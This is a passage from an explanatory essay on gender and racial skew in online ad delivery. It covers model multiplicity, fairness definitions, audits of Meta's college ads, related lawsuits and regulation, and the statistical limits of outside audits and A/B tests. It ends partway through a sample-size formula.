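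This is weak evidence against the Google findings, because Schmidt and Hahn compared models of different sizes rather than retraining one model on the same data. They also measured which items could reach anybody. Two ad models could both reach someone with the warehouse ad and still show it to different people.

### When disagreement changes the make-up of an audience

Models that disagree about individuals can still have the same skew. In the 100-person example, if half the people in each row are women, half of every model's audience are women, even though the ambiguity is 100%. But if everyone who follows the second page is a man and everyone else is a woman, model B shows the ad only to men and model C only to women, although each is still right about 75 people.

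How much retraining changes the mix of people who see an ad depends on whether the estimates for members of a group move together. Take the earlier example in which men's estimates average 1.8%, women's average 1.6% and the ad goes to anyone above 1.7%. Suppose training moves each person's estimate up or down by 0.1 points at random, independently in each run. About 17% of the men and 17% of the women would see the ad in one of two runs but not the other. Across a large audience, these changes would cancel out, and the audience would be 33% women both times.

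Now suppose one run raises every woman's estimate by 0.1 points and the other lowers it by 0.1, while the men's estimates stay the same:

| How estimates move | Average relative prediction difference | Women in audience, first run | Women in audience, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for each person | About 6% | 33% | 33% |
| Together for all women | About 6% | 42% | 19% |

Google's measure would be about 6% in both cases, lower than the 7.5% that Shamir and Lin achieved. The size of the average difference alone therefore doesn't show whether the audience is stable or whether skew has changed.

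Real models probably fall somewhere between the two cases. People with similar histories share many of the same embeddings, so a model's estimates for them tend to move together. But an error that affected all women across all ads would show up in billions of responses, and training would correct much of it. A single job ad provides far less data. If women see it 10,000 times and click 1.6% of the time, it gets 160 clicks, and chance typically moves that number by about 8%. That is too few clicks to tell reliably whether a model's estimates for women are 6% too high or 6% too low. Retraining is therefore more likely to change the skew of one ad than the average skew across a platform.

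In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) constructed an example in which two models were each 80% accurate but gave different results in 29% of cases. With one model, the share of actual negatives wrongly marked positive was 32 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second. With the other, it was 25 points lower. They propose choosing between such models at random for each decision, with probabilities set to balance the groups' error rates among people for whom the models give different results. Everyone else's outcome would stay the same.

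Models can also score similarly on a group measure but make different predictions for individuals. In the rearrest data, Marx and colleagues tried to choose among similarly accurate models by looking for the smallest gap in accuracy between Black people and others, but 102 models were within one percentage point of the best on that criterion. A platform that chose its ad model by a group average could face a similar tie, and the model it picked could still determine whether a particular person sees an ad.

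The experiment with 100 language models is the strongest evidence that chance can affect a group-related pattern, but it measured associations between words, not audiences. The Google papers come from real ad systems but don't compare social groups. A direct test would be to retrain an ad model several times on the same log and run each copy with the same ads and rival bids. If the share of women in the warehouse ad's audience varied between copies by more than sampling error, chance in training would be part of the cause.

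### Making models agree

A developer can use the disagreement between two models to correct them instead of choosing one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed a method for this called Reconcile. Suppose one model gives each of 10,000 people a 3% chance of clicking, another gives each of them 1%, and 250 of them, or 2.5%, click. Nobody can check the estimate for one person, but the group's click rate shows that the second model has the larger error. Reconcile raises the second model's estimates for these people by 1.5 points, to 2.5%, and then looks for another group on which the models disagree.

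Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the method 4,517 times on data on subjects such as crime, credit and income. It finished in one to seven rounds, generally made the models more accurate, and in nearly all cases removed every disagreement large enough to count.

However, the method only counted disagreements of more than 20 percentage points. Ad models that estimate click rates of around 2% would almost never differ by that much, so the method would leave them unchanged. An ad platform might need a threshold of 0.2 points, and would then need about 20,000 showings to measure a group's 2% click rate with a standard error of 0.1 points. Lowering the threshold from 20 points to 0.2 would also raise the theoretical limit on the number of rounds by a factor of 10,000, although the experiments finished far below their limits.

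Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model will bring the worse one close to the same accuracy for that group. The guarantee applies only to groups above a minimum size:

**minimum share of the population = √(4ε + 3α)**

Here ε is the gap that counts as a disagreement, and α is the share of people on whom the models must disagree before the method acts. The experiments used ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. At those values, a group must make up at least 97% of the population for the guarantee to cover it, so the guarantee would not cover any minority. Setting both to 0.01 lowers that minimum to 26%. The method may do better in practice than the proof guarantees, but a platform would have to check the results for each group.

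When developers reconcile more than two models, the order also affects the result. Behzad and colleagues reconciled the same kind of models on income data in different orders and got final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. The developer's choice of order is therefore another arbitrary influence on the predictions.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, point out that two models with close estimates can still lead to different decisions if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. They also prove that reconciling two models can make decisions worse. In their example, a hospital treats patients whose estimated chance of illness is above 50%. Reconciling the models improves their average accuracy but moves a healthy patient's estimate above the cutoff, so the patient gets unnecessary treatment.

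Du and colleagues developed a version that also corrects the models for a fixed list of decisions. That could suit a hospital with a few possible treatments, but the cutoff in an ad auction changes whenever the best rival ad does.

Making models agree also doesn't remove skew. If men click on the warehouse ad more often than women, two reconciled models will both give men higher estimates. A platform could instead search equally accurate models for the one with the least skew, as some legal scholars argue organisations should have to do.

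## Accurate prediction or discrimination

Choosing the least skewed of several accurate models only makes sense if the skew is a problem, and a platform can reply that it isn't. Men may see more warehouse ads because they are more interested in warehouse work, in which case a model that has learned this is working as intended. Ali and colleagues note that showing ads to the people most likely to engage with them is a central promise of online ad platforms, so this "relevance defence" applies to most of what these systems do.

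### Skew, error, unfairness and unlawful discrimination

"Bias" can mean several things that can occur separately, including skew and error. Error is a gap between the model's estimate and the true response rate, and a model can have it without skew. Suppose 3% of women and 2% of men would click on the warehouse ad, but the model estimates 2% for both. The audience could be even, although the model underestimates women's click rate and would show them the ad more often if it were accurate.

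Whether an ad-targeting model is unfair is a moral question about what people are owed, while whether it discriminates unlawfully depends on the statute, the kind of ad and the place. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, points out that a system can treat people unfairly without breaking discrimination law, because most statutes cover only listed traits such as sex or skin colour. If a model never showed job ads to people with old phones, that might be unfair, but it would be hard to challenge unless old phones were more common in a protected group.

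### The relevance defence

Applied to the warehouse ad, the defence runs:

1. Men and women respond to the ad at different rates.
2. The model predicts those rates correctly.
3. Showing people the ads they respond to serves them.
4. So the skew is justified.

Men and women respond differently to some ads, but the skew in who sees an ad doesn't always match those differences. Women saw Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad less often than men, even though they were more likely to click on it. It also matters whether the response counted is a click or a conversion, as Corpus and Koenecke found in the state agency's campaigns.

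Any difference in qualifications between the groups can't fully explain the skew, because the 2021 audit found skew between Facebook ads for the same kind of job. The audit doesn't rule out a difference in preferences, though. Two equally qualified drivers may prefer different employers, and a platform could say it was responding to those preferences.

It is harder to check whether the model predicts correctly, because only the platform has its estimates and click records. Aleksandra Korolova, who co-wrote several of the audits, told The Intercept (2024) that outsiders can't tell whether Meta's system reflects what individuals really want, reproduces biases in its historical data, or optimises for clicks instead of real-world actions. Korolova thinks Facebook should have to prove that its delivery reflects real preferences. That seems reasonable, since only Facebook can, although failing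 to prove it is not evidence that the model is wrong. The defence that the model predicts accurately is weakest for a new ad. Viewers' reactions to the pictures could not explain the skew in who was shown the transparent images, so at that stage the system was relying on what it had learned elsewhere.

### Skew from a perfect predictor

Suppose the model predicts every click correctly, and 30 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women would click on the warehouse ad. It shows the ad to those 50 people and nobody else. The audience is 60% men, although the model has made no mistakes and everyone who was interested has seen the ad.

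Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, make this point in general terms. A perfect predictor still gives groups different chances of seeing an ad if different shares of them are interested in it. Improving accuracy therefore can't be relied on to remove skew. They compare several definitions of fairness, including:

- **Statistical parity:** the same share of each group sees the ad.
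- **Equality of opportunity:** among people who would click, the same share of each group sees the ad.
- **Predictive parity:** among people who see the ad, the same share of each group clicks.

The perfect model meets the last two definitions and fails only statistical parity. Someone who accepts either of those definitions could reasonably call its skewed audience fair.

Real models only estimate probabilities, which makes the defence weaker even if every estimate is correct. Take the earlier example in which men's chances of clicking average 1.8%, women's average 1.6%, and the ad goes to anyone above 1.7%. The table compares this with showing the ad to the likeliest half of each group, which takes the same number of showings:

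| | One cutoff for everyone | Half of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Men who see the ad | 69% | 50% |
| Women who see the ad | 31% | 50% |
| Click rate among men who see it | 1.90% | 1.96% |
| Click rate among women who see it | 1.83% | 1.76% |
| Would-be clickers who see it, men | 73% | 54% |
| Would-be clickers who see it, women | 35% | 55% |
| Clicks per 1,000 men and 1,000 women | 18.8 | 18.6 |

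With one cutoff, a woman who would have clicked is about half as likely to see the ad as a similar man. The platform could still say that it treats men and women alike, because those who see the ad click at nearly the same rate. The model's predictions reflect women's slightly lower average click rate, but it can't identify most of the women who would click, so these women miss the ad because of how other women behave.

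Equalising the audience here would reduce clicks by about 1%. The reduction is small because most of the people who would start or stop seeing the ad have estimates close to the cutoff. It would be larger if the groups' interests differed more.

### Whether a click shows what serves someone

The defence also assumes that people benefit from seeing the ads they respond to. Clicks may be a good enough guide to which of two shoe brands to show someone, but past exclusion may have shaped how people respond to job ads. If women rarely click on warehouse job ads because they have learned that warehouses rarely hire them, a model can predict this correctly and still help to perpetuate it by showing them fewer of those ads.

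Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, using its staff's earlier admission decisions as training data. The staff had apparently favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program did too. A program that predicted the staff's decisions more accurately would have reproduced their discrimination more closely.

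One could argue that an ad platform didn't create these preferences and shouldn't override them, since a woman who doesn't want warehouse work gains little from an ad for it. That is a fair point about her, but the platform is acting on a prediction, and some of the women it doesn't show the ad to do want the job. Korolova objects more broadly that, even if the predictions are right, society has decided that some kinds of opportunity are too important for past patterns to determine who hears of them. For example, it is illegal to withhold ads for homes in white neighbourhoods from Black buyers, whatever the history of those neighbourhoods.

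### For-profit and public colleges

Sometimes the group that sees an ad more often is the one at risk of harm. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) tested this with ads for US colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Earlier studies found that students at for-profit colleges defaulted on their loans more often and earned less than comparable students elsewhere.

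The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

All six offered online, part-time degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more, so differences in location or school grades should have mattered little. Each had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta, which gave the platform data to learn from.

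The researchers ran the ads between April 2023 and April 2024. Each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. As in the earlier audits, the researchers inferred race from region and repeated each test with the regions swapped. Both ads in a pair ran for the same 24 hours, each with a $50 budget and the traffic objective. The ads in the first set showed a logo or a campus picture, and their headlines differed only in the college's name.

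In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad had the larger share of Black viewers, and in five the difference was statistically significant. The exception was one of the two American InterContinental tests. In one of the Strayer tests, the gap was seven percentage points.

The researchers then used the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges' ads more often pictured Black people and the public colleges' more often pictured white people, so the researchers chose examples that fit this pattern. The skew was now significant for all three pairs. The audience was 58% Black for Strayer's ad and 47% Black for Colorado State's, a gap of 11 points, according to BestColleges' *Meta’s Algorithm Targets Black Users With ‘Predatory’ For-Profit College Ads*. The colleges' own ads ran separately from the neutral ones, so the increase from seven points to 11 is less certain than either gap.

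The last set of tests used ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad reached a 52% Black audience, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. All three gaps were in the same direction, and two were significant. A university that has changed its marketing could therefore target Black and white people equally and still reach a disproportionately Black audience.

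These gaps are much smaller than the most extreme ones for job ads. The exact racial shares also depend on how researchers build the audience. When the team matched race to states instead of regions within a state, one for-profit ad's audience was about 52% Black in one version and 70% with the states swapped. The comparison within each pair is more reliable than the exact shares.

The study calls its results evidence of racial discrimination, but the experiment measured skew. Black users may have been more likely to click on Strayer's ad, perhaps because they knew people who had studied there, and the traffic objective rewards clicks. The paired design can't show whether a prediction that they would click more was correct. If it was, the assumption that people benefit from seeing what they click on looks especially doubtful. Someone can click on a college ad, enrol, and end up with debts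 and a degree that does little for their earnings.

Meta did not dispute the specific findings in its reply to The Intercept. Its spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said the company bars discriminatory ads and is building technology to make further progress.

### Ads that help people understand their own situation

All the definitions of fairness above are based on counts of who sees an ad or clicks on it. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out a kind of harm. It draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of an important part of their own lives. For instance, before the term "sexual harassment" was in common use, a woman could suffer it without a good way to explain what was wrong.

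Ads sometimes spread concepts that people use to interpret their experience, so ad delivery can affect who has those concepts. Quaresmini and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In hermeneutical deprivation, people don't see information that would help them make sense of their experience. For example, campaigns about Alzheimer's disease often target older people, so a younger person with early symptoms may not recognise them. In hermeneutical distortion, people repeatedly see a crude or one-sided account. Someone who keeps seeing ads with broad checklists of ADHD symptoms may wrongly conclude that they have the condition.

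Better prediction won't solve one problem with the relevance defence, which is that people may ignore an ad because they don't yet know it concerns them. A worker who doesn't know that an employer's behaviour might be illegal has little reason to click on a page about employment discrimination, but could benefit from it more than someone who already knows.

There is still little evidence that ads cause such harm. Quaresmini and colleagues looked at surveys about British AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987, long before online ad delivery. Heterosexual respondents were less likely than homosexual ones to report high exposure to the campaign. People who had seen the campaign reported moderate change or no change in their behaviour more often than substantial change. These are correlations in self-reported data, and Quaresmini and colleagues present them as an illustration.

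The paper also adds a penalty for these harms to Baumann and colleagues' model of ad delivery. In its simulations, a platform that considered only its own gain showed too few ads to the disadvantaged group. When withholding the ad was very harmful, fairness rules reduced the harm while only modestly reducing the platform's gain. But giving the harm a large weight without any fairness rule could concentrate the ads heavily on the disadvantaged group. A platform would also have to decide how harmful it is not to see a particular ad, and it's not obvious how it would measure that.

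### What equalising costs, and who pays

Platforms can also argue that equal audiences are too expensive. Baumann and colleagues simulated the cost with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, repeating each simulation 30 times. The simulated platform had everyone's true chance of clicking and showed the ad whenever doing so earned more than the alternative.

In the most unequal case, men's chance of clicking averaged 4.8% and women's 0.5%. Statistical parity cut 4% from the platform's gain in the auctions the ad entered. Predictive parity cut about 0.01%, and equality of opportunity also had almost no effect on the gain.

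The platform lost little under predictive parity because its preferred policy already came close to satisfying the rule, as with the two click rates in the table above. A platform could adopt this rule and call its system fair while changing almost nothing, so a small loss isn't necessarily a reason to prefer a rule.

Equalising an ad's audience can also harm one group without helping the other. Suppose retailers bid so much for women's attention that showing them the warehouse ad is very expensive. The cheapest way to equalise the audience may then be to show the ad to fewer men and no more women. This is called levelling down, and it happened in the simulations when the price difference was large. Baumann and colleagues prevented it by requiring the same total number of showings as before. More women and fewer men then saw the ad, and the platform paid for the change. In practice, the platform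 might pass that cost on to advertisers unless a regulator stopped it.

The simulations leave out details of real auctions, and actual costs could be lower because some women are cheaper to reach than others. The cost also depends on the method. Imana and colleagues report an alternative to Meta's VRS that showed ads to more people in every group and cost advertisers less. Corpus and Koenecke found that the state agency could reduce skew by including people whose gender Google had not assigned, while also lowering the extra cost of splitting the budget between men and women.

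### How US law draws the line

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as a platform would if it used a person's sex to decide whether to show a job ad. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. Implicit bias usually falls under disparate impact, because the model doesn't receive group membership as an input.

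A disparate-impact case typically has three steps. The person suing must first identify a practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The defendant can then use the relevance defence to argue that the practice serves a legitimate need. If that succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the need. The details differ between statutes, and not every discrimination law allows such claims.

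The last step makes the defence harder to sustain, because if another model predicts clicks equally well with less skew, the platform can't use relevance to justify the more skewed one. Model multiplicity suggests such models may often exist, but only the platform can search for them thoroughly. Courts would also have to decide how much worse an alternative may perform. In the warehouse example, they would have to decide whether 1% of clicks justifies showing the ad to 69% of men and 31% of women.

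The method in that example might itself be unlawful. Showing the ad to half of each group requires a cutoff of 1.8% for men and 1.6% for women, and a man just below his cutoff could complain of disparate treatment. A less skewed model that doesn't use anyone's sex avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to look for one.

### Private lawsuits against Meta

In *Liapes v. Facebook*, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from women and older people. One life insurance ad had gone only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 49. She challenged both the advertisers' targeting and Facebook's own delivery algorithm. A trial court dismissed the lawsuit, but the California Court of Appeal revived it in September 2023.

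California's Unruh Civil Rights Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and had at most a disparate impact. The judges disagreed, because Liapes had alleged that the algorithm used age and gender directly. They also held that optimising an audience does not excuse such use. A business may offer a discount to anyone with a coupon, since any customer could have one, but it may not treat customers differently by sex, even if doing so is more profitable.

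That reasoning does not extend to a model that looks neutral because age and sex are not among its inputs. Such a model's skew alone would not violate the Unruh Act, although a court could treat the skew as evidence of intent. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, thinks the ruling already goes too far. Insurers routinely charge different prices for life insurance by age and gender, and Goldman argues that the judges ignored this and treated publishing an ad as if it were selling a product. Facebook had also argued that women and older people might have seen other versions of the ads, but the judges could not consider disputed facts at that stage. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm representing Liapes.

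*Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, filed in Washington, D.C. in February 2025, is closer to implicit bias. The plaintiff, a civil rights organisation, alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Brookings describes the case as the first over discrimination in Meta's education advertising and one of the few that concern only ad delivery.

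Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the organisation had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused in July 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). Williams found that the complaint identified a practice, the delivery algorithm, and connected it to a racial disparity. At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Meta discriminated. It also does not decide whether relevance would justify the disparity.

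The lawsuit also challenges the relevance defence by claiming that Meta misleads consumers when it tells them it matches ads to people by relevance and value while steering education ads partly by race. The judge allowed this claim to proceed as well.

In both cases, Meta invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The California judges held that Facebook's tools had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content. Williams held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads, not from what the colleges said in them. Williams's reasoning could apply to almost any delivery algorithm, including one that never receives a protected trait as input.

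### Regulators in Europe and the United States

European law has a close equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads on Facebook. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads later that year. Both had received complaints from women's rights groups and Global Witness, a campaign organisation that had run test job ads. Neither decision is legally binding, and Meta said it disagreed with the French one.

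The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step changed the underlying statutes or affected state or local law, so private lawsuits like the Equal Rights Center's now matter more. To win, the Center will have to prove that Meta's algorithm caused the disparity, but Meta holds most of the records that could show whether it did.

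## What outside tests can and cannot show

Someone suing or studying Meta can, like any advertiser, choose an ad, an audience, a budget and a time, pick an objective from a menu, and read the platform's report on who saw the ad. The result also depends on the training data, how the model represents people and ads, the rival bids, and who happens to be online. Outsiders can't change any of these and can rarely see them. A test can therefore show that delivery is skewed without showing why, which statisticians call an identification problem.

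### Three causes of the same audience

Suppose three platforms all estimate that men click on the warehouse ad 2% of the time and women 1%:

| Platform | Women's true click rate | Reason for the estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided log | 2% | The log has one click from 100 showings to women |
| Misleading embedding | 2% | The ad's picture has nearly the same embedding as pictures in power-tool ads, which few women click on |
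| Accurate model | 1% | Women click half as often as men |

Given the same bids and rivals, all three platforms show the ad to the same mix of people. Buying more ads would measure the skew more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal which kind of platform produced it. That matters for reducing the skew, because showing the ad to more women would correct the lopsided log but might do little about an embedding that the platform computes from the picture alone.

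A well-designed outside test can narrow down the possible causes of a skew. Ali and colleagues used transparent images to trace one skew to software that analysed the pictures, but they did not establish how that software had learned its associations.

### From varying the viewer to varying the ad

In a 2015 study, Datta and colleagues varied the gender of Google accounts and found that female accounts saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs. The study tied the disparity to the account's gender but could not show who was responsible. The advertisers might have aimed the ads at men, other advertisers might have outbid them for women, or Google's model might have predicted fewer clicks from women. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* points out that the method could not separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from the effects of competition and user activity.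 Google also had each account's stated gender and could have used it directly, which would not be implicit bias as defined here.

In a paired-ad test, researchers vary the ad instead of the viewer and keep the targeting, timing and rival advertisers the same. Price can still affect who sees each ad. Suppose showing an ad costs 1.0 cents for a man and 1.2 cents for a woman. The platform values one job ad at 1.3 cents and the warehouse ad at 1.1 cents, whether the viewer is a man or a woman. The first ad then reaches both sexes, but the warehouse ad reaches only men, even though the platform's predictions don't differ by sex. This price difference can't explain the most extreme results, such as the cashier ads whose audience was 85% female, because higher prices for women can only push an audience towards men.

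The test can't show which part of the platform treats the two ads differently. The gap could begin in the retrieval model's selection of ads for the auction, the estimated action rate or the quality score. A difference in any of these could come from the training data, the embeddings or chance variation in training.

### Repeating a test on a changing system

Nobody can run exactly the same test twice, because Meta trains its central ad model continuously and people's responses to the first test become part of its training data. Even the platform may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Braun and Schwartz (2024) note in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that it may not save the criteria it used to choose each ad's viewers.

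When a repeated test gives a different result, the change is hard to interpret. Suppose a test finds a gap of ten percentage points between two audiences, and a repeat a year later finds a gap of four. If each ad reached 1,000 people, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could plausibly explain the drop. Even if the drop is real, it could come from a better model, different competing advertisers or a different season.

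Researchers can still check whether a general pattern recurs. The 2021 audit of job ads found gender skew on Facebook two years after Ali and colleagues did, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, replicated their findings with European audiences. These repeated results are unlikely to be a one-off accident, although the cause may have differed each time.

### Finding out who saw the ad

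When a platform doesn't report a trait such as race, auditors infer it from location, using voter files to target Black people in one set of counties and white people in another. They then swap the counties and run the ads again, because people in one set may use the platform more. Suppose an ad has no racial skew, but people in the western counties see 20% more ads than people in the eastern ones. The audience appears to be 55% Black when the Black voters are from the west and 45% Black when they are from the east. Averaging the two runs gives the correct figure of 50%.

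Only a few US states publish voter files that include race, and tests that use these files describe registered voters in those states. Elsewhere, a tester can infer race from surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds of being Black rather than white are 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. A tester who accepts any label with a probability above 50% would label all of these people Black and be wrong about a third of them.

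### How wrong labels hide skew

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tried this method on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. With a 50% cutoff, about half of the people labelled Black were not Black, and about 18% of those labelled white were not white.

They then worked out what such errors would do to a paired-ad test. The tester wants an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people but actually gets about 9,600 Black people, 19,500 white people and 900 others. One ad has no skew and reaches 6.5% of everyone. The other reaches 5.7% of the Black people and 7.3% of everyone else. Its viewers are, after rounding:

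| | Black | White | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 422 | 521 | 33 | 976 |
| Labelled white | 122 | 909 | 35 | 1,065 |

The tester sees only the totals, which suggest that 48% of the skewed ad's viewers are Black, compared with 50% for the other ad. This gives a Z value of 1.39, below the 1.64 the test requires (lower than the usual 1.96 because it looks for a gap in only one direction). With correct labels and an evenly split audience, the same skew would have given 43% and 50%, with a Z of 4.07. Because of the errors, the tester also can't see that, of the Black and white people who saw the ads, only 28% were Black for the skewed ad and 33% for the other.

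Wrong labels can't create a gap in this example, because if neither ad is skewed, both reach the same mix of correctly and incorrectly labelled people. But this assumes that the skew depends on people's true race and not on whatever made the labels wrong. The labels depend partly on neighbourhood, so if the platform favours certain neighbourhoods, a test could overstate the racial gap. Imana and colleagues cite a study by Rieke and colleagues in which using inferred race sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated disparities among Uber users, though the method could still be useful for finding their direction.

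A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. Let x be the chance that a Black person in the audience saw the skewed ad, and y the chance for everyone else. Of the 15,000 people labelled Black, 7,466 are Black and about 7,534 are not. Of those labelled white, 2,156 are Black and about 12,845 are not. This gives two equations:

**7,466x + 7,534y = 976**

**2,156x + 12,845y = 1,065**

Solving gives true rates of about 5.7% for x and about 7.3% for y. When Imana and colleagues recalculate the audiences from such rates, Z rises to 3.73.

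That figure is too optimistic. The correction widens the measured gap from about 2.2 points to 5.5, but it magnifies random variation in the counts just as much, and the usual formula for Z doesn't allow for this. The corrected test would raise false alarms more often than the intended one time in 20. Imana and colleagues corrected for the expected error and left variation in that error to future work. Their method estimates the size of a gap better but doesn't strengthen the evidence that one exists.

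Targeting more people or using a stricter cutoff is safer. Their simulations imply that the true gap must be at least this large, in percentage points, for the uncorrected test to find it:

| People targeted | Race known | Race inferred, 50% cutoff | Race inferred, 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

A 90% cutoff leaves out everyone whose name and address are ambiguous, so the tester must start with a longer list. The people who remain may also be less typical of their group.

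### People the platform cannot label

Few advertisers use voter files, and most rely on the platform's own labels. Google labels people male, female or unknown, based on their settings or browsing. If a fifth of an ad's viewers are unknown and the rest are half men and half women, the true share of men could be from 40% to 60%.

The state agency that advertised help for new businesses could not find out why its click campaign reached more men than women. It could still try to reduce the skew by running separate campaigns for men and women and controlling the budget of each, so that Google could not move money from one group to the other.

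The drawback is that campaigns for men and women exclude everyone whose gender is unknown, and Google doesn't let advertisers target those people on their own. Corpus and Koenecke got around this by adding them to one of the other groups. They ran a campaign for women alongside one for men and unknown users, and alternated this with a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknown users. Alternating kept the campaigns from competing with each other. They did this for six weeks in early 2025, dividing the budget evenly between men and women, for both the click and conversion objectives. The table gives men's share of the labelled viewers:

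| Objective | Original campaign | Campaigns for one gender | Campaigns for one gender and unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

The evidence that including unknown users reduced skew is weak, although Corpus and Koenecke describe it as a middle ground that does so at a lower cost. For clicks, the 99% confidence interval runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, which includes the original 55.0%. At the scale of the original campaign, including unknown users would reach about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 more for the single-gender campaigns. For conversions, the single-gender campaigns turned a slight lean towards women into a larger one towards men. Including unknown users gave the result closest to 50%, but its interval also contains the original figure.

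The effect on cost was clearer. The price of 1,000 showings was lowest in the original campaigns, higher in the campaigns that included unknown users, and highest in the campaigns for one gender. Including unknown users also narrowed the price gap between reaching men and reaching women. An advertiser who cares mainly about cost, or about not excluding anyone, might include them even if it does little to reduce skew. One who cares mainly about skew would probably do better to target each gender separately and keep adjusting the budgets as prices change.

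The original campaigns ran from April to November and the split campaigns in January and February, so this was not a paired test, and the season or a change in Google's system may have affected the comparison. The campaigns for one gender also ran as part of the alternating design, not in a separate trial.

Corpus and Koenecke simulated the gender of the unknown users to check how much those users might affect their estimates of skew. The estimates barely changed when they assumed an even split, or the same split as among labelled users. When they assumed that 58% of unknown users were men, a figure based on market research about Google's users, the estimated share of men rose. The simulations can't establish which assumption is right.

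The agency had trouble getting even its own results. Its marketing contractor held the data and kept no documentation, so the agency had to request figures as it needed them.

### Why advertisers can misread their own tests

The selection that auditors try to measure also distorts advertisers' experiments. Many platforms offer A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad. The platform splits the audience at random, and each half can see only one version. Within each half, the platform still chooses who sees the ad, and it may choose different kinds of people for each version. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

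A 2018 Facebook test run with the City of Detroit used 14 ads, 12 of them for city jobs, and targeted people aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of city hall. The ads reached 96,150 people over three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, 49.7% for data analysts and 47.4% for patrol officers. These gaps are much smaller than the most extreme ones in earlier audits, but with so many viewers they are too large to be due to chance.

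Divergent delivery can even make the worse ad look better. In one of Braun and Schwartz's examples, an ad that emphasises words competes with one that emphasises numbers. The audience contains two types of people, "Poets" and "Quants", and the table gives the extra responses that each ad produces per 100 people who see it:

| Ad | Poets | Quants | Quants as a share of viewers | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
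| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The words ad works better on both types, but the numbers ad does better overall because the platform showed it to more Quants, who respond well to either ad. If 57% of each ad's viewers had been Quants, the words ad would have done better overall, 23 to 20.

An advertiser can't correct for this, because platforms report results for broad groups such as age and gender, not for the types of people that their models distinguish. Comparing only women doesn't solve the problem, since the women who saw one ad may differ from the women who saw the other. Some tests also withhold each ad from a random group of the people the platform selected for it. This measures each ad's effect on the people selected for it, but the platform still selects different people for each ad.

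The result is still useful to an advertiser who only wants to know which version will do better on the same platform, as long as the algorithm doesn't change. But it can mislead an employer who wants to know what appeals to women. Suppose women click less often on a warehouse ad that pictures a forklift than on one that pictures a team. The employer might drop the forklift, even though the same women would have liked both pictures equally. For the same reason, a platform can't settle whether women are less interested in an ad by pointing to the click rate among the women it selected to see the ad.

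Braun and Schwartz don't expect platforms to turn this selection off during tests, because it brings in more responses.

### What a finding of no skew means

A test that finds no significant gap may simply have been too small. Suppose about half of an ad's viewers are women and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual threshold of 1.96. The number of viewers needed is:

**viewers per ad = 3.92 / gap²**

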